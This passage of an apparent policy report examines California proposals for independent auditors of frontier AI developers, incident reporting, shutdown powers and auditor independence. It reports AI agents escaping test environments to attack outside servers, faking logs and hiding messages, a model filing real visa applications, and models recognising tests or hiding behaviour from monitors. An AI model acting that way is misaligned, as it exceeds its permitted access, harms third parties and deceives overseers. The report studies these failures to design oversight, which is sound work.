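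GovOps also advised the state to refer to national and international standards, which would save work and spare companies some conflicting requirements. But the publishers of some international AI standards charge for copies, as Hadfield and Clark had complained, so most Californians might be unable to read the full requirements of a state rule that relied on them. Some of the most important subjects may also have no suitable standards. OpenAI said in November that none existed yet for embedded evaluations.

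The state would also have to decide how far the rules reach. The governor's office announced baseline standards for "all AI developers", whereas SB 53 applies its strictest duties to only a handful of companies. "All AI developers" could include both a start-up that adapts someone else's model to sort invoices and a laboratory training a model that can attack computer networks. GovOps also recommended changing the test for a large frontier developer, so it evidently did not intend to treat all developers identically. It is unclear how much a small company would have to do, because nobody has written the standards.

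### Testing before release, and whether auditors would work on site

The companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53 concentrates on release. For models used only internally, the state has little information besides the company's own summaries.

An unreleased model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which shows why the earlier stages matter. Eight days before GovOps published its advice, Ziosi and her co-authors called in their Carnegie study for a stronger system of evaluators. GovOps went further and recommended compulsory independent testing.

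Newsom had also asked whether large frontier developers should have to place IVOs on site. The clearest evidence of GovOps's answer is a statement by Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, an AI policy group, in the Governor of California's collection of reactions. His list of what GovOps had called for begins with "Mandatory embedded evaluators". A Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026) also described a plan to "embed independent safety monitors inside labs".

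In the announcement, the governor promised "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" but did not mention where the auditors would work. Lost Coast Outpost's list of the recommendations also omitted this. Still, Woodside's wording is plain and the governor's office republished it, so GovOps seems to have recommended on-site auditors as a requirement rather than as one option among several.

The word "ongoing" is also stronger than Newsom's wording. He had asked about on-site IVOs that carried out "periodic audits and evaluations", and an on-site auditor could still examine the company only twice a year. Ongoing oversight would give the auditor a better chance of noticing an incident like the one in May, when agents reached the internet from OpenAI's tests.

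A mandate to embed auditors could still allow very different levels of access. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their outside assessors as embedded, but METR has much broader access at Anthropic than Transluce has at OpenAI. Unless a bill specified the access required, a developer might be able to satisfy the mandate with the narrower access.

### Licences, assignments and a surcharge

GovOps can already end an IVO's recognition under SB 813, but recognition is optional, and an organization that lost it could still test models for any company that hired it. GovOps now wants the state to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. If the law required developers to use licensed auditors, an auditor that lost its licence would lose most of its business in the field.

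That would make revocation a serious threat, but officials might hesitate to carry it out because few organizations can assess a frontier model. Revoking one licence could leave a developer without an auditor during a training run, and the remaining auditors might not have enough staff to take over. The state would need a plan for replacing an auditor quickly, or it might be unable to risk revoking a licence.

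Even a competent auditor may be reluctant to upset a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that they can keep working with them. A licence would not remove that pressure if the company could still choose a different auditor the following year. GovOps advised the state only to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI read the report as leaving the Legislature to decide how auditors are selected and paid.

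GovOps also recommended a surcharge on the fees that AI companies would pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. According to California Assembly staff, SB 53 set up a group within GovOps to plan the cluster, which is supposed to support AI research and safety testing. Governor-elect Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign.

The surcharge might not raise much. Suppose eight developers each paid their auditors $5 million a year, and the state added 10 percent. CalCompute would get $4 million a year, less than GovOps once estimated it would cost just to run a registry of auditors. The existing arrangements would contribute even less, because METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. A surcharge on fees would raise the most from auditors with a commercial relationship to the company.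 Legislators would also have to decide how to treat free computing and other payments in kind.

A better argument for connecting the two programs is that a public cluster could make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. METR relied on free tokens from Anthropic to analyse its data, and auditors could do some of that work on the cluster instead. They would still depend on developers for the tests themselves, because the cluster could not run Claude or GPT unless the developers handed over the models.

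### Faster incident reports and protection for more whistleblowers

GovOps recommended shortening the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents. Newsom had suggested the second change when he asked about covering the recent losses of control. Both changes are necessary, because a shorter deadline has no effect on incidents that the definition excludes.

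If the new rules had applied in July, they would have affected Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic had found three break-ins in its records by 24 July, so it would have had to tell the state by about 26 July, before any of the victims knew. It tried to contact them on 27 July. OpenAI connected its alarm to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it would have easily met the deadline.

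However, an OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' activity on the internet by the end of May, so whether OpenAI would have been seven weeks late depends on what counts as discovering an incident. If the clock starts only when senior staff understand what has happened, companies with poor internal communication get more time. Legislators could avoid this by starting the clock when any employee responsible for safety or security learns the basic facts.

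Officials can warn a victim or ask a company to pause its tests before they have a full explanation of a failure, so a short first report, followed by corrections, would give them something to act on. Two days is not long to investigate a complicated failure, and a company's first account to the state might be wrong. Anthropic needed more than a month to correct its own explanation of the July findings. Bullock thought the recommendations on incidents were very close to what he would have proposed, but cautioned that much would depend on the law's exact wording.

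The report recommends extending SB 53's whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators had removed from the bill in September 2025. A company may be able to threaten former employees with a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, even though it can no longer fire them.

The change might still miss some embedded auditors. An auditor assigned and paid by the state would arguably be working for the state and not as the developer's contractor. The same problem could arise with a nonprofit that takes no money from the developer. A bill should therefore name auditors and their employees, especially because AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees only when they report their own employer.

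### What auditors would verify about self-improving AI and shutdowns

Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. For example, a company might use thousands of copies of a model as programmers to design and test its successor. Outsiders now know about this mainly from what companies volunteer. GovOps wanted the state to have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, and the disclosure would help the state decide whether to use that power.

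Computing is attractive as a measure because companies already track it, and a figure from their systems is harder to inflate than the employees' guesses that METR collected at Anthropic. But it is hard to decide what to count. An AI agent might use very little computing to write the code for an experiment that then occupies thousands of chips for a week. The company's reported figure could be hundreds of times larger if the rule counted everything the agent had started rather than only the agent's own work. Someone would also have to decide whether an engineer who accepts a few suggestions from a coding assistant is automating AI development.

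An embedded auditor could check how the company drew these lines, compare the reported total with its computing records, and ask researchers what the agents were doing. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of frontier AI, agreed with GovOps that the IVOs' first priority should be monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement. That priority is sensible given what METR found at Anthropic in November.

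But figures on computing alone would not have shown METR how much AI was speeding up the company's research. More efficient methods can let a company automate more research with the same number of chips, and the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 has already become outdated for a similar reason. A limit on self-improvement based on a fixed amount of computing could fail in the same way. Bullock called this part of the report a ban, whereas the governor's office referred to a power to "cap" the practice. A cap would depend much more on the auditors than a ban would, because the state would have to measure what it was limiting.

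On Newsom's "kill switch", GovOps advised that developers of large AI systems should have to show they can shut down their models in an emergency. They would also need verified plans for containing a dangerous model. State officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to act.

OpenAI's agents had spread to outside servers as well as the company's own network. To convince an auditor, a demonstration would have to show that a shutdown order would reach both and that an agent with administrator access could not block it. The result could change whenever the company rearranged its systems, so an annual test might be out of date within weeks. Newsom had asked about verification "on an ongoing basis" for this or a similar reason.

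### The first responses

The day after the report came out, the governor's office published a collection of reactions under a headline about leaders from across the country celebrating it. All of the reactions were favourable, as is normal for a press release, so they are useful mainly for showing what informed supporters noticed and what they thought was missing.

AVERI welcomed the combination of government standards and independent checks, and supported counting research spending when deciding which companies are large. It also urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers, writing that "Frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar." Woodside also wanted Newsom and the Legislature to act at once. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, as Moses explained, and a faster start generally requires a two-thirds vote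 or a special route such as the budget. A bill passed on the normal schedule in 2027 would therefore not take effect until 2028.

According to Woodside, GovOps wanted the state to be able to issue emergency orders and also to require corrective action, which the governor's summary had not mentioned. The power to require corrective action could be one of the most useful recommendations. Most of what an auditor finds will be too minor to justify shutting down a model but too serious to ignore, such as a monitor that misses a tenth of the agents it should cover. Without the power to order repairs, officials could only issue an emergency order or ask the developer to fix the problem voluntarily.

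Bullock called the report "excellent" and was pleasantly surprised by its advice on emergency shutdowns, which he had expected to be silly. He was also encouraged that GovOps left the Legislature to decide who would select the auditors and who would pay them. That optimism is harder to share, because an auditor's independence depends heavily on both.

Lost Coast Outpost reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the conversation on issues such as the independent evaluation of AI models. His statement did not commit Anthropic to supporting a legal mandate.

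Becerra promised to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law, and to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". His list did not include limits on self-improving AI. One statement is weak evidence of his position, but the omission matters because he, not Newsom, will negotiate with legislators over which proposals survive.

### Who would perform each step

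The recommendations would change the early steps of self-policing the most. Companies would no longer be the only ones writing rules and testing models, but they would still be the main source of incident reports and published information. The table compares their position under SB 53 with the one that the Governor of California and Lost Coast Outpost describe.

| Step | Who performs it now | Who would perform it |
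|---|---|---|
| Writing the safety rules | Each large developer, in its own frontier AI framework | The state, which would set minimum standards |
| Choosing an outside auditor | The company, if it wants one | Undecided; state officials might assign auditors |
| Testing the model | Company staff, and any evaluators the company invites | Licensed independent auditors, from training to deployment, alongside the company's staff |
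| Judging the results | The company | Auditors, who would check compliance with the state's standards |
| Deciding what to publish | The company, above a legal minimum | The company, with a new duty to disclose computing used to automate AI development |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | The company, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The company, within 48 hours and for more kinds of incidents |
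| Warning the authorities from inside | Employees whose work concerns critical safety risks, with legal protection | Those employees, and also contractors and former employees |
| Shutting down a dangerous model | The company | The company, or the state if the company refuses |

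## What an embedded auditor would see and report

Legislators who want auditors inside AI companies have to decide what those auditors may examine and whom they may tell. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can find out what a model is able to do by testing it, but needs access to records and staff to find out whether the company ran such tests in time.

### Kinds of access

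An auditor with query access, often called black-box access, sends a model questions or tasks and reads its responses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators had only this access at the end of 2025. Brundage works at AVERI, the auditing nonprofit. His more than 40 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them would gain from a larger market for audits.

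An auditor can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by querying it, for example by getting it to write a working cyberattack. Proving that a model will not do something is much harder. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of every 100,000. An auditor who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the behaviour, and would need about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance. If the model has a million conversations a day with users, the behaviour would occur about ten times daily. These odds also hold only if the auditor's conversations resemble real ones. A model that misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase could pass any number of tests that lack the phrase.

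Access to the model's internals removes some of this guesswork. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and an auditor who can read these scores can calculate how likely a harmful answer was even if the model never gave it. With the weights, the auditor can also train the model briefly on problems it failed. If its results improve sharply after very little training, it probably had the ability already and was either holding back or answering a badly designed test. Auditors also need versions without the usual safeguards, because a thief or a clever user might remove them. Even full access to the weights, however, would not show an auditor who has been using the model.

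Training logs and computing records can show whether a model was trained on the questions in its safety tests, what behaviour the training rewarded, and whether the company ran a large training job it had not mentioned. Agent logs record what models did on real tasks. They would have been especially useful in 2026, since Anthropic found its January intrusion only while assembling transcripts for METR. But OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs, so an auditor would want copies that no agent can alter, and network records to compare them with. A developer may also have deleted the relevant files. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep, and that developers make it easier to establish which agent did what.

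An auditor with access to internal documents, such as risk assessments, incident reports and records of decisions, can check whether the company followed its own procedure. Outsiders can sometimes do part of this work. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. Anyone could check whether the assessments had been published, but only someone with internal access could find out whether OpenAI had carried them out.

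Documents also tend to describe how work is supposed to happen. An auditor can ask the engineer on night duty what they do when the monitoring system raises 400 alarms before morning, and the answer may differ from the manual. It may also be wrong or guarded, particularly if the engineer's manager chose who would speak to the auditor, so the auditor has to check it against the logs.

An auditor who attends the meetings where managers decide whether to release a model can hear arguments that nobody writes down. This is the best way to check a claim such as "our safety team can stop a release", because the auditor sees what happens when the team tries. Managers could still decide privately beforehand. The auditor might also start giving advice and later have to judge a decision they helped to make, which AB 1405 is meant to prevent. Auditors should probably observe these meetings without taking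 part, even though that is awkward in a small group.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels, meant to indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Undisclosed models, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
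| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, computing records, unredacted safety arguments, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, continuous monitoring, safety-related internal messages, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring system itself, or collusion |
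| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that they had repeated the company's tests and that the company had followed its release rules for this model. The conclusions at both levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. The auditor would need a level 3 audit to say with confidence that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

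In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had several features of level 2, including interviews and internal data, although METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

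The ongoing oversight that GovOps recommends would last as long as a level 3 audit, but an auditor could work in the company's office every day for three years and still have only level 1 access. Legislators could specify the level they want, though level 3 may not be feasible yet. It depends on detailed records of what a company's chips were doing, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge are technically difficult to produce.

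### From training to internal use and release

During training, an auditor could compare the company's computing records with the runs it has disclosed, which would also show whether a model had passed the threshold in SB 53. The auditor could test copies of the model saved at different points to see when a dangerous ability appeared, then check whether the company noticed. The auditor would also examine who could copy the weights. A company may protect its public product well but its research network badly, and an intruder who steals the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards.

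The next stage begins when employees start using the model. An auditor would want to know how many employees have access, what the model may do without human approval, whether the monitoring system covers all of the model's work, and whether the company finished its risk assessment before employees started using it. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively", so an auditor might have to decide whether use by 50 researchers running thousands of agents qualifies.

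Internal use deserves this attention because staff may give an unreleased model more freedom than any customer would have. A coding agent inside a laboratory can work on the software that trains its successor, close to the model weights and the monitoring system. An accurate audit of the chatbot on sale could miss the model that matters most. Brundage and colleagues warn about audits that examine a company's best-behaved model and treat it as typical.

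California's main public disclosure, the transparency report, comes too late to help because the California Legislature requires it only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. A developer need not publish a report for a model that never leaves the company. Sensibly, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer cannot refuse an auditor by arguing that access would force it to publish. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessments, although tests at that stage would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

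At release, the auditor's main job is to confirm that the model customers get is the one the company tested, with the same safeguards switched on. If the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter the day after an audit, the audit may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues would therefore match the timing of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occurred. Automated monitoring would continuously track settings and the model's behaviour.

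### Whom the auditor would tell

Most findings should go first to managers, who can quickly fix problems such as a faulty monitor. But managers also have release dates to meet, so the auditor needs a way to report directly to the board, which can overrule the chief executive. SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' anonymous safety reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. The law gives auditors no equivalent right. A bill could create one, but urgent warnings would need to reach the board much faster than once a quarter.

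*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full audit report to the board, the responsible executives and, "in some cases", regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. Legislators would have to decide in which cases regulators receive the full report. If GovOps or OES received only a summary that the company had approved, officials would learn little more than they do from the companies' own risk summaries today.

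The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The auditor would confirm that the summary was fair, because a company could otherwise publish a favorable summary of a critical report. The company could correct factual errors in the draft report. If it disputed a conclusion, the auditor could record the objection in the final report for readers to judge.

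### Trade secrets, security and redaction

Companies have good reasons to worry about admitting auditors. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Each additional person with access to model weights is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. An auditor who works for several competing laboratories may also accidentally carry ideas from one to another. Even a safety test can be dangerous if its questions and answers would help someone make a biological weapon.

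Other industries have ways to handle such secrets. When one company considers buying another, it may appoint a "clean team" whose members read the target's confidential records but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit organization could similarly let only a few of its people see an AI developer's training methods, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can also run an auditor's private test on a developer's private model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the auditor. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this with software from OpenMined, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

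Companies could also require auditors to use monitored laptops. That would protect secrets, but it could let the company see what an auditor was investigating and which employees had written to them. A bill could limit the company's use of the monitoring records to investigating suspected leaks.

Once an auditor's report reaches the state, someone may request it under the California Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and employees' warnings from disclosure, but it does not mention auditors' reports. Other exemptions might apply, but a company would reasonably want legislators to write a specific one. The state constitution requires legislators to explain what interest any such limit protects. For SB 53, they argued that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

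That argument supports keeping descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses secret. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold the fact that an auditor found a developer in breach of the law, because the state could publish that fact without giving attackers anything useful.

Under SB 53 and the voluntary agreements, the company largely decides what to remove from the public version, which is how Anthropic came to withhold most of METR's best evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends sending disputes to an arbitrator or, once one exists, a standards body. It also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

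### A constructed example: a model under test reaches a real server

The following case is invented. A large frontier developer is testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. On day 1, a mistake in the network settings lets the model reach the internet. It guesses a password, enters a hospital supplier's server, copies 300 customer records and continues the test. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not try to hide what it did.

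On day 3, a test engineer notices unexpected traffic, corrects the settings and records the repair in the team's log. The engineer assumes the model only downloaded some software. On day 20, a security analyst traces the traffic and realizes what happened, but the supplier has not noticed anything.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder incident from 2026. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government and disclosed it in October.

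Under SB 53, the hypothetical developer would probably never have to report the break-in to OES. The break-in injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and involved no deception, so it is not a critical safety incident. OES might read about it in the company's next quarterly summary of internal risks, if the company assessed the incident. The engineer could warn the Attorney General, but might not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but there may be no violation here.

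Only the company could act quickly. It could suspend the tests and warn the supplier on day 20, but SB 53 does not require it to do either. OES has no power under that law to order repairs. The Attorney General could sue if the developer's framework had promised to keep such tests offline, but would first have to hear about the incident.

**Under a voluntary agreement,** what the assessor sees depends largely on its assignment. Suppose the assignment covers agent monitoring and includes the team's log. The assessor reads the engineer's entry on day 5, asks about it, and traces the traffic by day 6. Managers hear about the break-in two weeks sooner than they otherwise would and can warn the supplier. If they do nothing, the assessor may be able to go to a committee of the board, as Transluce can at OpenAI.

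A confidentiality agreement could forbid the assessor from telling the state or the supplier, and SB 53 does not protect outside contractors who make such reports. The public might read about the incident months later, or never, if the agreement barred the assessor from publishing results about internal models. An assessor assigned to review the company's tests for deception might not have opened the log.

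Under the November recommendations, the wider definition of incidents would presumably cover the break-in, and the developer would have 48 hours to report it. (The ASSURE Act also has shorter deadlines than SB 53.) The report would be due on day 5 if the 48 hours ran from the engineer's observation, or on day 22 if they ran from the analyst's discovery. A mandatory auditor would reduce this uncertainty. If the auditor traced the traffic and told managers on day 6, the company could hardly claim a later discovery, so its report would be due no later than day 8.

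State officials could then require the company to correct its network controls. The emergency shutdown power that the Governor announced would add little, because the engineer had already closed this connection. The auditor would have legal protection if the law treated them as a contractor. A bill would still need to specify whether the auditor must report directly to OES if the company does not, and who must warn the supplier.

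If the password had been harder to guess, the model would have reached the supplier's login page and failed. GovAI would make developers report such near misses as well, including those during training, testing and internal use, and would require independent investigations of the serious ones. Near misses can reveal the same faulty settings as actual incidents, without a victim. There could be a great many of them, so the law would need a threshold to keep OES from receiving a report for every blocked connection.

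### Models that recognize tests, and other scientific limits

The auditor in this example has a fairly easy job, because the break-in happened and left records. Predicting what a model will do is much harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

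Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a harmful model could recognize the test. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model would sabotage the company's work. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes the auditor's test, and a harmful one passes only if it recognizes the test. If a harmful model would recognize the test one time in ten, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to about 1 percent. If it would recognize the test nine times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9 percent. The auditor may not know which of these two cases applies.

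Access to logs of internal use helps an auditor check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, because a model fixing ordinary software for an employee has less reason to suspect one. The auditor can compare the model's conduct in those logs with its conduct in evaluations, or build new tests from real tasks. Neither method is conclusive. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Anthropic's did when they treated real companies' systems as part of a simulation. An auditor who sees good behaviour may not know whether the model believed the situation was real.

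Even a test that the model does not recognize may measure the wrong thing. Written questions about virology might show that a model knows the textbook, but not whether it can help someone trying to grow a virus work out why an experiment failed. The score could also lose its meaning once the state made it a legal threshold, because companies would have a reason to train their models for that test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors keep their tests private and companies promise not to train on them. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in the test material. If a model later reproduced that text, they would know the company had broken its promise.

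Auditors also lack agreed criteria for sufficient evidence of safety. Two competent auditors could study the same records and reach different verdicts, and Brundage and colleagues want someone to measure how often that happens. Meanwhile, auditors could write down before each test what result they would count as a failure, so that neither they nor the company could change the standard afterwards.

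For now, auditors can be much more certain about a company's conduct than about how its models will behave in future. They can establish that staff ran the promised tests before release, or that the monitoring system missed a tenth of the agents, but not that a model will never cause a catastrophe. A law that treated a clean audit as proof of safety would therefore mislead people. Audit results also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the model version, settings and other conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or go back for review when any of them changes.

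## Who would choose and pay the auditors

Rif Saurous of METR described to the California Senate a "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, Lost Coast Outpost reported. This pressure affects even auditors who take no money from the laboratories. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models and uses large amounts of free tokens from them.

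Others in the field describe the same pressure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He blamed this for many of the evaluators' practical complaints. Some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks, and often had to share one connection with capped usage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators had admitted to her that they were careful because they wanted to be given access again.

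In *METR DFIR Role*, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer (2026) describes this dependence in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He writes that the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, with data OpenAI had assembled and about $400,000 in credits it had donated. For their first two visits they had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked. OpenAI also commented on the draft's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", and METR incorporated its comments. METR disclosed these terms itself, and its report on secret messages and faked logs was unflattering. Still, a company that can comment on the emphasis of a report about itself may soften the report without changing any facts.

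A law that changed only who pays auditors would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. METR's experience suggests that the power to choose an auditor, or to deny one access, can matter more than the fee.

### Four arrangements

California's two 2026 laws restrict auditors' financial ties to the companies they examine, but developers may still choose their own auditors. GovOps advised the state to consider assigning auditors but did not recommend doing so. Legislators have about four arrangements to choose from.

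| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hires and pays | Weak, because the auditor wants the next contract | Good if the company wants a searching audit, since it knows the field | Fast; the two sides only need to sign a contract |
| The state assigns, the company pays | Better, if the company cannot refuse the auditor or bargain over the fee | Depends on whether officials can tell good auditors from bad ones | Slower, unless officials keep a list of approved teams ready |
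| The state assigns and pays from pooled fees | Better still, because no money passes between the two | The same, though the state can set fees high enough to attract experts | Slow to set up, then similar |
| Public employees do the work | No client to lose, though some may hope for a job at the company | Hard to recruit on government pay | Slowest to build, but quick to respond once on site |

The middle two arrangements need officials who understand the work well enough to buy it. A company that wants to know whether its model can help someone grow a virus will probably choose a better biology team than an official with a list of licensed firms would. But a company can also deliberately choose a weak team if it would rather not know the answer.

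Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* suggests a variant, a network of independent institutes at universities or nonprofits with their own computing power and stable funding. Such an institute could keep its experts between assignments and would not depend on any one company's goodwill to survive. It would still need a legal right of access, because researchers without a relationship with a laboratory often cannot get full access to its models and training data.

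### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

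Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to be audited every year. The auditors in the study were private firms. They visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

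Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per report on average, and reportedly as little as 10,000 (about $200), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a real audit and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors'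 pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To check audits under the old system, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of the plants that had kept it, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, a drop of about 80 percent.

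In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the plants had cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) compared with plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

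Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still falsify the readings if nobody checked them. Re-checks alone would do little if auditors could still win clients by being known for leniency, and even a randomly assigned auditor cannot take measurements that the fee does not cover.

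The trial did not show how industry would react to a levy, because the researchers had raised the money for the central pool themselves. Two years may also have been too short for plants to find ways of influencing auditors they had not chosen. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit report.

### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat already required auditors to have professional qualifications and be recertified, limited repeat audits, and threatened auditors with the loss of their licence. California's laws and the November recommendations rely on similar safeguards. In Gujarat, these safeguards failed as long as plants chose their own auditors, which is a good reason for legislators to do more than consider having the state assign them.

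The effect in AI would probably be smaller, because there would be less dishonesty for better incentives to remove. Nobody suggests that METR sells invented findings. The worry is that even a capable and well-meaning evaluator will ask for less, accept a narrower assignment or soften its wording. Better incentives might still improve its reports.

Re-checking would also be harder. Two engineers who test the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and a large difference suggests one of them is wrong. AI auditors have no such common measure of how dangerous a model is. But an AI audit includes many plain factual claims, for example that the company ran a test before release or that its monitors covered every agent. If auditors reported on each of eight developers every quarter and checked 50 such claims per report, they would check 1,600 a year. A small state team could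 re-check a fifth of them, or 320, much as the engineers did.

The state could also plant faults to test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. State officials could arrange with a few trusted people at a developer to put a harmless false entry in a log or switch off one monitor in a test system. This would help with the problem that Bova and his co-authors found in regulatory markets, because officials would already know about the fault and could tell if a careless auditor missed it.

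Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, as in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could measure sulphur dioxide. AI auditors are more specialized. A biosecurity group such as SecureBio cannot easily replace Transluce, which examines tests for deception, and California might have only two or three suitable teams for some subjects. Choosing among them at random would still prevent the company from picking its own auditor, but it would sometimes remove a team that had spent months learning how that company works.

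The effect of honest audits also depends on the regulator's powers. Plants in Gujarat cut pollution because the regulator often imposed penalties and could respond to an honest report by closing a plant or disconnecting its electricity. Under SB 53, a frontier developer risks a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Honest audits might change its behaviour much less unless California also gave officials the power to order repairs.

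### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Dario Amodei had bank supervisors in mind when he promised evaluators employee-like access. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks year-round. Banks fund the agency through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their examiners or send them away, and corruptly obstructing an examiner is a federal crime.

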